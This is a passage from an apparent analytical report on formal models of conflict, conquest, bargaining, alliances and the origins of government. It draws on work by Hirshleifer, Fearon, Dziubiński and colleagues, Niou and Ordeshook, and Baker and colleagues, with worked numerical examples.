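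In the contest over land under the difference form, more contenders made the even division easier to sustain, which is the opposite of their effect in Papazyan's model. Each contender for land kept spending the same fraction of its resources on fighting. Papazyan's families, by contrast, can stop investing, and in a large group they have so little chance of winning that keeping up with the others is no longer worthwhile.

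#### Institutions

Papazyan uses λ to represent institutions as well as luck. Laws that limit how much money or force can influence a decision give a lower λ. In the model, equality survives in larger populations when λ is higher or the cost of maintaining power, c, is lower, because both changes give each family a stronger reason to keep up with its equals. Raising λ from 4 to 5 increases the limit from 12 families to 15, and lowering c from 0.3 to 0.2 increases it to 18. Such laws therefore lower the limit, although one might expect them to protect equality.

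A higher λ helps only societies that are already close to equality. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025), a revised version of the paper, points out that where power is already unequal, a higher λ speeds up its concentration. Under a dictatorship, making power costlier to build or quicker to decay reduces the dictator's power, while a higher λ can increase or reduce it.

#### How general the result is

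The revised version also shows that the conclusions do not require the difference form and hold under milder conditions. A more important assumption is that the prize stays fixed as the population grows. According to the paper, equality can survive if resources grow fast enough. In the example above, growth in proportion to the population is enough if there are somewhat more than 0.075 units of the prize per family. The result is therefore more convincing for a fixed number of high offices or a single oil field than for an economy in which each newcomer adds to output.

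Papazyan leaves coalitions and investment in production to later work. Coalitions could matter a great deal, because the powerless families in a large dictatorship outnumber the dictator but never act together.

The result also depends on how far ahead families look. In the basic model, each generation cares only about its own contest. If families are patient enough, the only stable outcome is for all of them to hold the maximum level of power, because catching up requires only a temporary sacrifice and the benefits last indefinitely. Each family then uses resources to maintain as much power as it can hold, but its chance of winning is still one in N, the same as if no family held any power.

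## Conquest and deterrence among contenders who look ahead

Each of Hirshleifer's contenders chooses a level of fighting and keeps to it. A real government can wait to attack until its neighbours have worn each other out, or take tribute instead of fighting. It can also foresee that a rival who gains a province now will be harder to resist later. The threshold of m = 1 comes from a calculation that leaves all of this out, and it might not hold when contenders look ahead.

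### Wars that eliminate the loser

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) replaces the steady struggle with a series of wars. Each ruler controls a kingdom with fixed resources, and a network shows which kingdoms can reach each other. In every round, one ruler is picked at random and either stays at peace or attacks one or more neighbours in turn. If he stays at peace, another is picked, and the game ends once every ruler has declined to fight. An attacker commits all his resources. The winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders with others, and the loser is eliminated.

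The chance of victory follows the ratio form, with resources in place of fighting effort. A ruler with 60 units who attacks one with 40 wins 69 per cent of the time at m = 2 and 55 per cent of the time at m = 0.5. The winner ends up with all 100 units, so the richer ruler can expect 69 units in the first case and 55 in the second. War therefore increases the expected resources of the richer side when m is above 1 and of the poorer side when m is below 1, the same threshold as in the contest over land.

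With three kingdoms, the timing of an attack matters too. Suppose each has 100 units and two of them fight. The winner, which now has 200, then fights the third.

| Decisiveness (m) | Expected resources of each of the first two to fight | Expected resources of the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 124 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 |

At m = 2 the third ruler is worst off, because he faces an enemy twice his size. To avoid this, every ruler attacks at the first opportunity. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that the same happens at any m above 1, with three or more kingdoms and in any network that connects them all. Even the poorest ruler attacks, and the wars continue until one ruler holds everything.

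At m = 0.5, the ruler who stays out of the first war does best. Whoever starts a war can expect 88 units instead of the 100 he already has, because the third ruler will attack the winner. The prospect of this second war keeps all three at peace.

This peace requires the kingdoms to have fairly similar resources. If two have 100 units each, it lasts only while the third has less than about 171. Above that, the third kingdom is worth attacking even if a second war follows. More generally, Dziubiński and colleagues show that one sufficiently rich kingdom always leads to hegemony when m is below 1. They also calculated outcomes for ten kingdoms, using 1,000 random draws for each combination of settings, and found peace more often when resources were drawn from a narrower range.

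Peace also depends on the third kingdom's survival. If only two unequal kingdoms remain and m is below 1, the poorer one attacks and one of them disappears. Hirshleifer's two contenders would gradually return to an even division in the same situation, because the loser of a round keeps some land, whereas here a ruler who loses once has nothing left to recover with.

To test whether the result for m above 1 depends on letting a ruler attack several neighbours before anyone can respond, Dziubiński and colleagues also studied a version with one attack per turn. They prove that hegemony still follows if only one ruler is strong, meaning that he can attack his rivals in an order that always leaves him richer than the next one. For several strong rulers, they calculated outcomes for ten kingdoms and values of m from 2 to 32, and every case ended in hegemony. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2021)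 note in the published version that the winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first and then quickly. The contest over land at m = 1.2 followed a similar course.

These rulers fight alone. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) considers alliances and finds that two agents may join against a third even though they foresee turning on each other afterwards.

### When war destroys part of the prize

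So far the winner has taken over the loser's kingdom undamaged. Suppose instead that a war destroys a fifth of the two sides' combined resources. A ruler with 60 units who attacks one with 40 now fights for 80 units instead of 100. At m = 2 he can expect about 55, less than the 60 he keeps at peace. He gains from attacking only if m is above about 2.7.

Attack is most tempting when resources are divided about 70 to 30 between the two kingdoms, and even then the attacker gains only if m is above about 2.3. If the kingdoms are nearly equal, the richer one's advantage is too small to make up for the destruction. If the other kingdom is very poor, the richer one will almost certainly win but will lose more of its own resources than it captures.

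When m is below 1, the poorer side is the one that may attack. At m = 0.5, it attacks if its rival has more than about twice its resources. Between m = 1 and m = 2.3, neither side gains from attacking, however unequal their resources. Two kingdoms that look ahead can thus be safest from each other at values of m that would make Hirshleifer's anarchy unstable.

Destruction also makes buffer states possible. In an example from Dziubiński and colleagues, m is 16, and two kingdoms with 10 and 9 units can reach each other only through a small one between them. If these two shared a border, the richer would attack. But if the small kingdom has 1 unit, conquering it would leave the 10-unit kingdom with 8.8, because the war destroys a fifth of their combined 11. It would then face the 9-unit kingdom as the weaker side. All three stay at peace as long as the small kingdom has less than 1.79 units,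 but a larger one would be worth conquering.

When m is below 1, heavier losses from war do not always help preserve peace. Dziubiński and colleagues point out that fear of a second war deters a ruler from starting the first, so if losses are heavy enough to rule out the second, the ruler may have less reason to avoid the first.

### Settling under threat

Contenders who can foresee the damage from fighting have a reason to bargain. In Skaperdas's version of the guns-and-butter model, two countries first choose their guns, then negotiate over the butter, and fight only if they fail to agree.

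Suppose each of two contenders has 100 units of resources, m is 1, and each has spent 50 on guns. Together they have 100 units of butter. If war destroys a fifth of it, the winner gets 80 and the loser nothing, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both would therefore accept any division that gives each at least 40, such as an even split of 50 each.

Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable bargains. If a government values butter by its square root, an even chance of getting 80 units or nothing is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 20, so it would accept any share above 20.

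Contenders have a third reason to settle when goods are more useful together. Skaperdas gives the example of a war in which the winner takes the contested land but the people living on it flee to the loser. The winner then has too much land for its workers, and the loser has too little. Suppose each side has 100 workers, they contest 100 units of land, and output is the square root of land times workers. If they fight, the winner produces 100 and the loser nothing, an average of 50. If they divide the land evenly, each produces about 71.

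None of this lets the two countries disarm, because each one's guns determine what it can demand. If they divide the butter according to their chances in a war, they spend exactly as much on guns as they would if they expected to fight.

Other rules of division can reduce arming, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose each country receives what it could expect from war, plus half of the butter that peace saves from destruction. Guns then affect how only four-fifths of the butter is divided, so each country spends 44 on guns and ends up with 56 units of butter instead of 50.

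### Concessions that strengthen the other side

A bargain over land, unlike one over a consumable good such as butter, changes each side's strength in the next negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide a territory anew in each round. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them, and the chance of winning depends on how much territory each held in the previous round.

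War never happens in this model as long as the territory is finely divisible and the odds of winning change smoothly as territory changes hands. The first state always finds a demand just small enough that the second prefers yielding to fighting. The second state may still lose all its territory through repeated concessions.

The outcome depends on how strongly a little extra territory changes the odds of winning when the states are nearly equal. In the ratio form, this sensitivity is m. Suppose a gain in the next round is worth 90 per cent as much as a gain now, and war would reduce the second state's payoff by a quarter of what the whole territory yields in one round. If the sensitivity is 1.5 and the states start with half each, the first holds 55 per cent of the territory after 20 rounds, 64 per cent after 40 and 83 per cent after 60. In the 61st round it demands the rest, and the second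 state gives in.

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the division of territory moves toward 55 to 45 from almost any starting point. If the first state starts with 80 per cent, it has to give up land, because the second would have a 35 per cent chance of winning a war while holding only 20 per cent of the territory. After 20 rounds the first state has 59 per cent. It keeps a small advantage because it has the right to make the proposals.

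The threshold of 1 is therefore the same as Hirshleifer's, but Fearon emphasises that the reasoning differs. He argues that highly decisive conflict is unstable in Hirshleifer's model because each side wants to put everything into arms, leaving nothing to divide. In Fearon's model, nobody chooses how much to arm. Each concession changes the odds in the next round, and above the threshold the change is so large that the weaker side must concede still more. If the contenders put more weight on the future, the concessions are smaller and the process is slower, but the outcome is the same.

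Fearon also shows that much the same paths follow under other negotiation rules, as long as either state can fight instead of accepting a deal. The assumption that the odds of winning change smoothly is harder to relax. If two states face each other across a river and the first foothold on the far bank brings a large military advantage, the state holding that bank has no small concession to offer and may fight to keep the foothold.

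### When patience leads to war

People who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, since cheating today can bring retaliation tomorrow. Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos argued in 1996 that concern for the future can instead discourage cooperation if today's gains strengthen a contender's position tomorrow. A contender that values the future more then has more to gain from winning now.

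Garfinkel and Skaperdas apply this reasoning to the choice between war and settlement. A two-year version of the bargaining example can illustrate it. If the two countries settle in both years, each puts 50 units of resources into guns and gets 50 units of butter per year. If they fight in the first year, a fifth of that year's butter is lost, and the winner takes over the loser's land and labour. In the second year the winner has 200 units of resources and no rival to arm against, so it produces 200 units of butter. On average, war brings each country 40 units of butter in the first year and 100 in the second.

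By fighting instead of settling, each country thus gives up 10 units this year and expects to gain 50 next year. War is worthwhile if a unit next year counts for more than a fifth of a unit this year. No division of this year's butter can prevent the war, because both countries expect to gain from it. They could avoid it if they could commit to not arming next year, but nobody would enforce that promise.

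Because the countries expect war, they also arm more heavily in the first year. If next year's butter counts for half as much as this year's, each spends 81 on guns instead of 50. War is then worth 65 to each country, measured in this year's butter, while settling peacefully in both years would have been worth 75. The countries would have settled in the first year if they had not cared about the second.

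Fearon's states avoid this problem because they have no yearly arms spending for a war to eliminate. They can also transfer the territory itself.

Bargaining over resources can still fail if military strength changes for other reasons. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, study any number of countries whose strength varies partly by chance and partly with how much they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. If their patience is limited, peace is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when any inequality between them persists. Adding countries has no consistent effect.

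A simple two-country case shows why patience and lasting inequality can matter in this way. Suppose the countries divide 100 units of income a year indefinitely, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this income and give the winner the rest. One country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the two will be equally strong and split the income evenly. War now would bring the stronger country an average of 64 units a year, while peace would bring it at most 100 this year and 50 a year after that. If each year counts for half as much as the one before, peace is worth at most 150 units to it and war 128. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much, peace is worth at most 550 and war 640. War is worth more than peace to the stronger country whenever each year counts for more than 72 per cent as much as the one before.

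If the advantage were permanent, the weaker country could concede 80 units every year, and neither would want to fight. Equal countries would also stay at peace, since each would get 50 units a year by settling and an average of 40 from war. The danger comes from an advantage that is about to disappear, whereas for Hirshleifer a lead is dangerous because it will grow.

### How far states can disarm

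Fearon (2018) models states that both arm and decide whether to attack, and asks when they can remain at peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) restates this model and extends it to cases in which war occurs. In the model, two states each receive an income, spend part of it on arms and share the benefits of some disputed issues. A state that wins a war takes all those benefits, gains some value from the other's territory and no longer needs to arm, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

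Arms are pure waste while peace lasts, so both states would like to have as few as possible. But the fewer arms one state has, the more easily the other can build up and conquer it. Peace therefore requires each state to have enough arms to deter such an attack.

The amount of arms needed for peace depends on the offence-defence balance, which here means the attacker's chance of winning when both sides have equal forces. (Fearon's 1996 paper uses similar words for what this report calls decisiveness.) Suppose each state has an income of 100 per round and the disputed issues yield 20. The winner of a war gains 30 per round from the other's territory, starting in the next round, but loses 20 per round to war damage. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Suppose also that m is 1 and that a state can build up and attack before the other responds. The table shows the smallest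 amount of arms with which both can stay at peace.

| Attacker's chance with equal forces | Arms each state needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 33% | 7 |
| 37.5% | 11 |
| Above 40% | No amount is enough |

The last row arises because arms make conquest harder but also make peace more expensive. When an attacker has a 33 per cent chance of winning with equal forces, peace fails if each state has less than 7 units of arms or if each has more than 53. Above 53, a state would rather gamble on a war that could free it from the expense of arms.

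Decisiveness still matters, but the limit is no longer m = 1. If an attacker with equal forces again has a 33 per cent chance of winning, each state needs less than a fifth of a unit of arms at m = 0.5. Peace remains possible up to about m = 1.2. Above that, an attacker who spends everything on arms is too likely to win. The limit would be higher if war were more destructive or conquered land less valuable.

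Bressler and colleagues prove that as offensive advantage grows, peace first requires more arms and then gives way to war. They also argue that once war is certain, a further increase can make states better off. An extra weapon matters most when attacker and defender are evenly matched, so states spend less on arms when attacking almost guarantees success, and wars tend to end sooner. States are therefore worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where deterrence takes a lot of arms and any wars are long.

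This argument measures each state's expected welfare before anyone knows who will win, and it includes the benefit of ending anarchy. The improvement is worth nothing to the state that loses. Bressler and colleagues consider a strong defensive advantage best and prefer union by agreement to union by conquest. They also warn that governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be.

### What becomes of the threshold

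All these results assume that contenders calculate. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates 10,000 players on a grid who tend to copy neighbours that have accumulated more. Cooperators produce wealth, defectors exploit them, and fighters stake part of their resources in contests that follow the ratio form. With m below 1 and large enough stakes, fighters and cooperators can coexist, and cooperation survives at levels of temptation that would otherwise let defectors take over. If the cooperators die out, production stops and total resources shrink to zero.

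This somewhat supports the idea that a population can tolerate fighting as long as enough of its members produce. It is poor evidence about hegemony, because a loser forfeits only its stake and no player disappears.

Among contenders who do look ahead, the role of m depends on what a war can destroy and what a bargain can transfer.

| Model | Condition for several contenders to last |
|---|---|
| Hirshleifer, steady fighting over land | m below 1 and sufficient income |
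| Fearon, bargaining over land | m below 1 near an even division |
| Dziubiński and colleagues, war without losses | m below 1, at least three kingdoms and, in the example above, similar resources |
| Dziubiński and colleagues, war with losses | losses large enough to make attack unprofitable |
| Garfinkel and Skaperdas, settlement or war | destruction that outweighs the future gains from victory |
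| Krainin and Wiseman, changing strength | limited patience, helped by equal strength or lasting inequality |
| Bressler and colleagues, arming and attack | an affordable level of arms that deters attack |

When one war can eliminate a contender, anarchy may not last even if m is below 1, because the poorer of two unequal kingdoms will attack. If war is destructive enough, anarchy can last even if m is 1 or higher. The threshold is most reliable where resources change hands gradually, whether by fighting or by concession, because each gain then has time to affect the next. Where a single war can be decisive, contenders compare the value of victory with the burden of continued peace, and m is only one of the factors that determine whether they fight.

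## Groups and alliances

Nearly every contender so far has acted as a single decision-maker and fought alone. But each member of an army would prefer that someone else did the fighting, and a state with a stronger neighbour can look for allies. Both free riding within groups and alliances between groups can sustain anarchy when m is above 1, though neither does so reliably.

### When members leave the fighting to others

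Members of a group face a collective action problem. Each member bears the full burden of his contribution to a war but receives only part of the group's winnings, so he contributes less than would be best for the group. In 2006 Hausken built this problem into Hirshleifer's model and found that groups with free riders can continue to both fight and produce at values of m above 1, even if each member needs a high income.

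An extension of the contest over land shows how much free riding can save. Suppose the n members of a group hold equal plots, each decides how much of his own plot's resources to give to the war, and they share conquered land equally. A member who raises his contribution by 1 per cent raises the group's total by only 1/n per cent. The condition for the fighting share becomes

f/(1−f) = [m/(1−m)] × (N−1)/N × 1/n

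At m = 0.9, two unitary contenders each spend 82 per cent of their resources on fighting. Two groups of five spend 47 per cent, and two groups of ten spend 31 per cent. With 100 units of land in all, income per contender rises from 9.1 to 26.3 and then 34.5, although more people share it.

This saving does not move the threshold, because f still approaches 100 per cent as m approaches 1. The balance can survive above that point only if a group's force grows by a smaller proportion than its land. Free riding can have this effect, as the diseconomies of scale described earlier do, if conquest also brings in new members, because each member of a larger group has less reason to contribute. If doubling a group's land and membership raises its force by only 41 per cent, the scale exponent s is 0.5, and an even division is stable as long as m is below 2.

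Hausken found that the balance among groups becomes easier to upset gradually, with no sudden breakdown, as m rises, as fighting becomes more costly and as the groups differ more in fighting efficiency. It is also easier to upset when the groups are equal in size, which is surprising because equality helped preserve peace in several of the models above. The number of groups that can coexist falls as m rises, as it does for unitary contenders, but rises with the cost of fighting. The likely reason is that people fight less when fighting is costly and so have more left to live on.

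How much people free ride depends on what they can do with the effort they save. In Hausken's 2005 production model, each person divides his resources between producing, fighting other groups and fighting fellow members over the group's share. All output goes into one pool, so a member who holds back from the war and produces more has to share the extra output with everyone. With K equal groups, the fraction of resources that goes into fighting between groups is

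(K−1)m / (1 + (K−1)m)

regardless of how many members each group has. In the rent-seeking version, where the groups fight over an outside prize, a member keeps whatever he does not spend. With two groups of ten and m = 1 at both levels, he spends 180 times as much on fighting his own colleagues as on fighting the other group. In the production version he spends about the same on each.

For two groups, this is the same fraction as in the guns-and-butter model. It stays below 100 per cent for any value of m, so in a contest over output, fighting and production can coexist when m is above 1, even without free riding.

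Hausken's 2006 result refutes the general claim that anarchy must break down whenever m is above 1. Hirshleifer's result still holds for unitary contenders, such as a male elephant seal, which has no group members to leave the fighting to. An army with effective discipline is nearly unitary.

Stability that depends on free riding is also vulnerable to any group that ends free riding among its members. Suppose that m is 1.5, s is 0.5, and one of two groups introduces conscription, which doubles the force it gets from a given amount of land. It ends up with 64 times its rival's land. If conscription also makes its force grow in proportion to its land, its lead grows without limit. The rival therefore has a strong incentive to introduce conscription too, and once both have it, they are again much like Hirshleifer's contenders.

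### What allies gain by pooling their forces

Suppose three contenders hold 40, 30 and 30 units of resources, spend the same share of them on fighting, and contest everything at m = 1.5. If each fights alone, the leader's holding rises to 43.5. If the other two pool their forces and split what they win, the leader's holding falls to 35.2. The table gives the results for other values of m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader, all fight alone | Leader, rivals allied | Each rival alone | Each rival allied |
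|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.6 | 44.9 | 31.7 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 43.5 | 35.2 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 34.6 |

Two rivals gain from pooling their forces only if the decisiveness parameter m is above 1, because a double force then wins more than two single ones. Below 1, they do better separately. Weaker rivals therefore gain from combining under the same conditions in which a leader would otherwise take over.

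An alliance does not guarantee that all three contenders survive, however. At m = 1.5, the leader has over 80 per cent of the resources after five rounds if everyone fights alone, but about 4 per cent if the other two stay allied throughout. The two allies must then face each other with equal resources, and that even division is unstable. For all three to last, one of the allies has to change sides in time. After two rounds against the alliance, the former leader has 29 units and its rivals have 36 each, so it now needs an ally.

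### The balance of power

In 1986 the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook worked out when shifting alliances of this kind can preserve a system of states. They assumed that a coalition with more than half of all resources is certain to defeat the rest, which corresponds to an infinitely high m. A single state with more than half could therefore conquer all the others. If no state has that much, the outcome depends on which coalitions the states can form.

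A state is safe from elimination if it is essential, meaning that at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it. With resources of 45, 45 and 10, even the smallest state is essential, because either large state could form a majority with it. With resources of 35, 30, 25 and 10, the smallest state is not essential, because any two of the others have a majority by themselves. The others can therefore divide its territory. Anarchy survives if the three remaining states hold one another in check, which they can do as long as none of them gets more than half of the resources.

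In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable if no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter and requires that the division of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others. States can all survive without being secure in what they own. For example, suppose the leader in the 40, 30 and 30 example and one of its neighbours threaten to divide the third state between them. The third can save itself by giving the leader 10 units, which leaves holdings of 50, 30 and 20.

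At that point the transfers stop. The two smaller states together have exactly half, which is too little to defeat the leader. Neither will help the leader gain more, because a leader with more than half could destroy its helper next. This fear of betrayal protects the weakest state. If the leader could make a binding promise never to attack its partner, the two could safely divide the third. A greater ability to make binding agreements could therefore make this anarchy less stable.

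The 1986 theory assumed that coalitions could form. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, found that the balance would hold without anyone enforcing agreements in at least one abstract world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of physics. States in that world can hand over any amount of their strength, however small. Real states cannot easily do that, and some will not ally with an old enemy even when they need to. Growth is another difficulty, because the leader with 50 units gains a majority if it grows by 1 per cent while the others stand still. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, also concluded that geography allows only particular countries to tip the balance, such as Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

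### Free riding and the division of the spoils

Allies have the same collective action problem as the members of a group. Suppose three equal contenders fight over an outside prize of 100 at m = 1, so pooling brings no advantage by itself. Two of them may form an alliance in which each chooses its own contribution. If they win, they either split the prize peacefully or fight each other for it.

| Arrangement | Effort of each ally | Effort of the enemy | Allies' combined chance of winning | Average gain of each ally | Average gain of the enemy |
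|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 22 | 22 | 67% | 11 | 11 |
| Alliance, peaceful split | 6 | 22 | 33% | 11 | 44 |
| Alliance, then a fight over the prize | 2 | 16 | 20% | 3 | 64 |

If two allies plan to split the prize peacefully, each would receive only half, so each contributes much less effort than it would alone. Total effort falls by half, but only the enemy benefits. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, likewise found that free riding within alliances tends to make conflict less severe. If the allies expect to fight over the prize afterwards, victory is worth even less to them, and they would be better off without the alliance. Konrad, in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, reviews both difficulties and calls the second a hold-up problem.

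*Brothers in Arms* (2010) reports far less free riding in experiments than the theory predicts, even among allies who never met, communicated or played together again. The prospect of a later fight over the spoils did not discourage them from contributing either, but their solidarity could quickly disappear once they had beaten the enemy. If members of a group are as willing to contribute as these participants, free riding will do less to stabilise an anarchy than Hausken's result suggests.

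Rivalry between allies may even strengthen their war effort. In Niou and Zeigler's model, presented in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies commit more resources in advance because they distrust each other, which improves their chances against the enemy. The weaker ally commits a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one, whereas the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts that small members leave most of the burden to large ones.

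Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let subjects in a three-player contest choose whether to ally. Weakly motivated players had a reason to join an alliance, since they could rely on others' efforts. Strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone because they didn't want others to rely on theirs. An alliance can therefore attract the partners who will contribute least, although there was some evidence that players tried harder in an alliance they had chosen themselves.

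Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that victorious allies were more likely to fight each other when a peaceful division would have given them unequal shares. Expecting such a fight made them less effective against their common enemy. Allowing them to declare that they would not attack each other did not make peace more likely, because the declarations were not binding. Unequal shares are hard to avoid when allies differ in strength, because dividing by strength gives the weaker ally less, while dividing equally gives the stronger ally a reason to fight for more.

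### When nobody knows who is next

When an aggressor attacks his neighbours one at a time, each of them can hope that he will stop. Che, Huang and Lim (2026) model this hope in *First They Came for the Others*, with one attacker and two potential victims. The attacker knows how much he would gain from conquering each victim, but the victims know only that he would gain at least as much from the first as from the second. If the first victim fights, the second sees this and decides whether to join in.

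Suppose that each of two victims loses 100 if conquered and another 40 if they fight, whatever the outcome. The attacker has an 80 per cent chance of beating one victim and a 20 per cent chance of beating two together. A victim then loses 100 by surrendering, but on average 120 by fighting alone and 60 by fighting alongside the other. If the second victim knows that she is next, she joins the fight, and the first victim fights because he can count on her. Che and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker cannot rely on the victims' passivity to conquer both if they know his aims.

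If she is unsure, she compares a certain loss of 60 from joining with the risk of losing 100 later. She stays out unless she thinks the chance of being the next victim is above 60 per cent. The first victim foresees this and surrenders.

Her estimate depends on what an attack costs the attacker, including damage to his reputation. Let c be the cost of attacking one victim, on a scale where the most valuable possible conquest is worth 1. Suppose the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent draws, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the first victim is the one with the higher value. If the attacker expects no resistance, the chance that he also wants the second is

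(1 − c) / (1 + c)

This is 67 per cent at c = 0.2, 60 per cent at c = 0.25 and 33 per cent at c = 0.5. The more an attack costs, the more the attacker seems to have had a special reason for choosing that victim.

Raising the cost of aggression can lead to more of it. At costs between 0.2 and 0.25, nobody attacks because the victims would resist together. From 0.25 upwards, the second victim can reasonably stay out. If she does, the probability of an attack on the first victim jumps from zero to 94 per cent, and the probability of a later attack on her from zero to 56 per cent. Both probabilities fall again at still higher costs.

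The jump is not inevitable, because joint resistance is still an equilibrium above 0.25, and in this example it would deter every attacker. Which outcome occurs depends on what the parties expect of one another. Che and colleagues also describe an equilibrium in which the victims' response is uncertain, so an attacker who hopes for surrender sometimes meets a united defence. They suggest Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as such a case.

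The attacker benefits from anything that makes the first victim look like a special case, such as a well-known territorial claim. He can reinforce this impression with propaganda, while the first victim has reason to present the attack as part of a wider campaign. The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used the term "salami tactics" for removing his opponents slice by slice, and each remaining group could hope that the most recent removal had been an exception. This hope is harder to sustain when the attacker's gains from the first and second victims are closely correlated. A bystander may also keep hoping because the alternative is frightening, or imagine that staying neutral will earn her the attacker's goodwill.

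Treaties can make a bystander more or less likely to defend the victim of an attack. Under a collective-defence treaty, the bystander has more to lose by standing aside, whereas a non-aggression pact with the attacker reassures the bystander and leaves the first victim exposed. With three potential victims, the second may also be less willing to defend the first if she can expect the third to defend her.

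The need for uncertainty follows partly from how Che and colleagues set up the model. They let the bystander see the first victim fight before she decides whether to help, to rule out coordination failures. If both had to choose at once, each might surrender for fear of fighting alone, even if they knew the attacker's plans fully. With many bystanders, each might also leave the rescue to the others, so free riding could lead to conquest by stages even without uncertainty about the aggressor.

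Joint resistance must also be effective enough to be worthwhile. In the example, a second defender cuts the attacker's odds of winning from 4:1 to 1:4. Under the ratio form, doubling the defenders' force has this effect only if m is 4. If m were below about 1.4 and the other figures stayed the same, the victims would rather surrender than fight together, even if they knew the attacker's aims.

### Whether a lasting alliance is still anarchy

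An alliance can last for a long time without any authority over its members. A good test of whether it has such authority is what happens to a member who refuses to contribute. If the others merely stop helping that member, every member still relies on its own force and judgement, and the system is an anarchy. If the alliance can collect contributions by force and impose a division of the spoils, its members live in a hierarchy, and the alliance is a single contender in any anarchy that remains outside it. The same test would apply to a pact among AI systems.

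Many alliances fall somewhere between these cases. Members of a defence treaty may lose trade or reputation if they desert, but they are still free to do so. The problems that break alliances up also give their members a reason to create some authority. Ke and colleagues' subjects could not secure peace by declaring it, but an arbiter with the power to punish whoever attacked first might have secured it. An alliance that uses such an authority to overcome free riding and quarrels over spoils has become at least partly a government.

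Whether everyone should join one alliance depends on how its members would settle their own disputes. In Hausken's production model, suppose two groups of five fight each other at a decisiveness (m) of 1.5, and the members of each group fight among themselves at a decisiveness of 1. They spend 60 per cent of their resources fighting the other group and 36 per cent fighting each other, which leaves 4 per cent for production. A single group of ten would have 10 per cent left. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups reduces the overall severity of conflict, but that a single group of everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement if managing its internal conflicts uses up resources. Such a union would also have no outside enemy to keep its members united.

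## How one power comes to rule, and what history shows

When fighting is decisive enough for a lead to keep growing, the leader ends up ruling by conquest. Hierarchy can also arise when people agree to support a ruler because they expect to live better under him, or when someone with armed men guards producers in return for tribute. Hirshleifer's instability condition predicts only conquest. The other two routes depend on how much producers lose to theft and guard duty, so they can lead to hierarchy even where no contender could defeat the rest.

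### Agreeing to a ruler

Baker, Bulte and Weisdorf (2006), in *The Origins of Governments*, model a society much like the one in Duffy and Kim's experiment, with farmers who guard their crops and raiders who steal them. People switch between farming and raiding until both bring the same income. Here θ measures how easy it is to steal the harvest. If the society accepts a ruler, he decides how much time everyone spends on defence and collects a tax. He cares only about his revenue, but he must leave farmers enough that none turns to raiding.

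Suppose land is plentiful and a farmer who never stood guard would produce 100. Everyone's income is then 100 × (1 − 2θ) in anarchy and 100 × √θ × (1 − √θ) under a ruler.

| Ease of theft (θ) | Raiders in anarchy | Income in anarchy | Tax rate under a ruler | Income under a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 80 | 68% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 60 | 55% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 40 | 45% | 25 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 20 | 37% | 23 |
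| 0.45 | 82% | 10 | 33% | 22 |

People prefer the ruler to anarchy once θ passes 0.38, because life in anarchy is then much worse than at θ = 0.2, though life under the ruler is no better. Like the agent in Duffy and Kim's experiment, the ruler can order enough guarding to stop all raiding. A single farmer ignores this effect when choosing for himself. At θ = 0.4, farmers left to themselves spend 40 per cent of their time on defence, while the ruler makes them spend 63 per cent.

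Baker and colleagues assume that better farming makes theft easier, because it produces crops that sit in fields and granaries. In their model, a society therefore accepts a ruler once its technology passes a threshold. If theft did not become easier, better technology would raise incomes in the same proportion under anarchy and under a ruler, so it would not change which one people preferred. Some societies never reach the threshold because they have too few people to produce new ideas faster than old ones are lost.

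Baker and colleagues tested the link using the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which covers 186 societies ranging from African hunter-gatherers to the Aztecs. Of these, 102 had some political authority above the local community and 82 had none. They combined writing, storage, craft specialisation and reliance on farming into a technology index, which averaged 0.66 in the hierarchical societies and −0.85 in the others. In their preferred regression, each additional point on the index is associated with an increase of two-thirds of a level on a five-level scale of hierarchy, so the average gap between the two groups corresponds to about one level. Population density had no clear effect once they accounted for hierarchy's possible influence on density.

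They also suggest that storage is especially important, but the evidence for this is weak. In the regression they cite, the estimate for storage is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the estimate for craft specialisation is more precise.

A bigger difficulty is that the sample records whether a society had a ruler but not how he came to power. Full granaries give farmers a reason to want protection and a conqueror something to tax. Baker and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of technology by using climate, soil and distance from early centres of farming. But those centres may have spread government as well as farming, in which case distance would affect hierarchy directly. The model also leaves out wars between communities.

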